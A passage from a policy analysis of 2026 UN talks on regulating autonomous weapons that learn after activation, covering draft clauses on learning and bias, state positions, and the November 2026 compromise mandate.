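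The clause on learning is weaker than it looks, partly because the draft left "mission parameters" and "significantly" undefined. If a commander sets "military trucks" as the target and the model then learns to count farmers' canvas-covered trucks among them, someone could argue that the weapon's parameters stayed the same and only their meaning changed. The clause would mostly not cover retraining between missions, because it applies to changes the system makes without human intervention, and people train and approve each new version. The clause on modifications could cover both cases if someone noticed the effect. The bias clause named data sets but did not address bias that grows through updates.

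A later draft, from July 2026, contained a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC (2026) drew attention to both provisions in a working paper for the final session. The experts adopted their report in September without the references to those four qualities, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The adopted version also omits references to design and development, and to ethical considerations.

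Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Its list of deletions does not include the clauses on machine learning and bias, but this is only weak evidence that they survived. The loss of traceability still matters for learning systems, because investigators cannot connect an error with an update without records.

The definition in the adopted report may be broader than the earlier one, because it describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas older drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover sensors and analysis software that only feed into a weapon's targeting, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. On that reading, retraining a separate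 image model could count as a change to every autonomous weapon that uses its output. The group's chair considered the change in wording insubstantial, so states may well dispute the broader reading later.

### What states want

China has addressed learning more explicitly than most states. In papers for the expert group in 2018 and 2022, it listed "evolution" as one of five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. The other four are lethality, complete autonomy, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, and indiscriminate effects. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a self-learning weapon that can be switched off. The criterion also leaves open how to measure "human expectations", although a reviewed limit on learning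 could serve as the standard.

Austria and eight other states focused on bias in a joint working paper in 2024. Their concern overlaps with China's concern about learning after activation in cases of bias creep, where a weapon becomes more biased as it learns. But a ban on learning could still allow a weapon that was badly biased from the start, and a rule against bias could still allow a weapon to keep learning if it didn't treat any group worse as a result.

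Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* explains that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility in the wording on human judgement. Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they learn, but states disagree about what this rule requires of a learning weapon, as the dispute over repeated reviews illustrates. National guidelines would allow each state to keep its own interpretation.

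The convention's Review Conference considered the question in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, based on a Guardian article, describes Russia as leading the opposition and the United States as hesitant but willing to seek a compromise. It lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

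On 21 November, after all-night talks, the conference agreed on a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

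The mandate neither bans nor permits learning after activation. States that want a rule on it have until 2028 to define terms such as "mission parameters" and to decide whether the rule should cover retraining between missions. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block such a rule. In 2008, supporters of a ban on cluster munitions avoided the consensus requirement by concluding a separate treaty, but countries that oppose a ban on self-learning weapons could decline to join a similar one.
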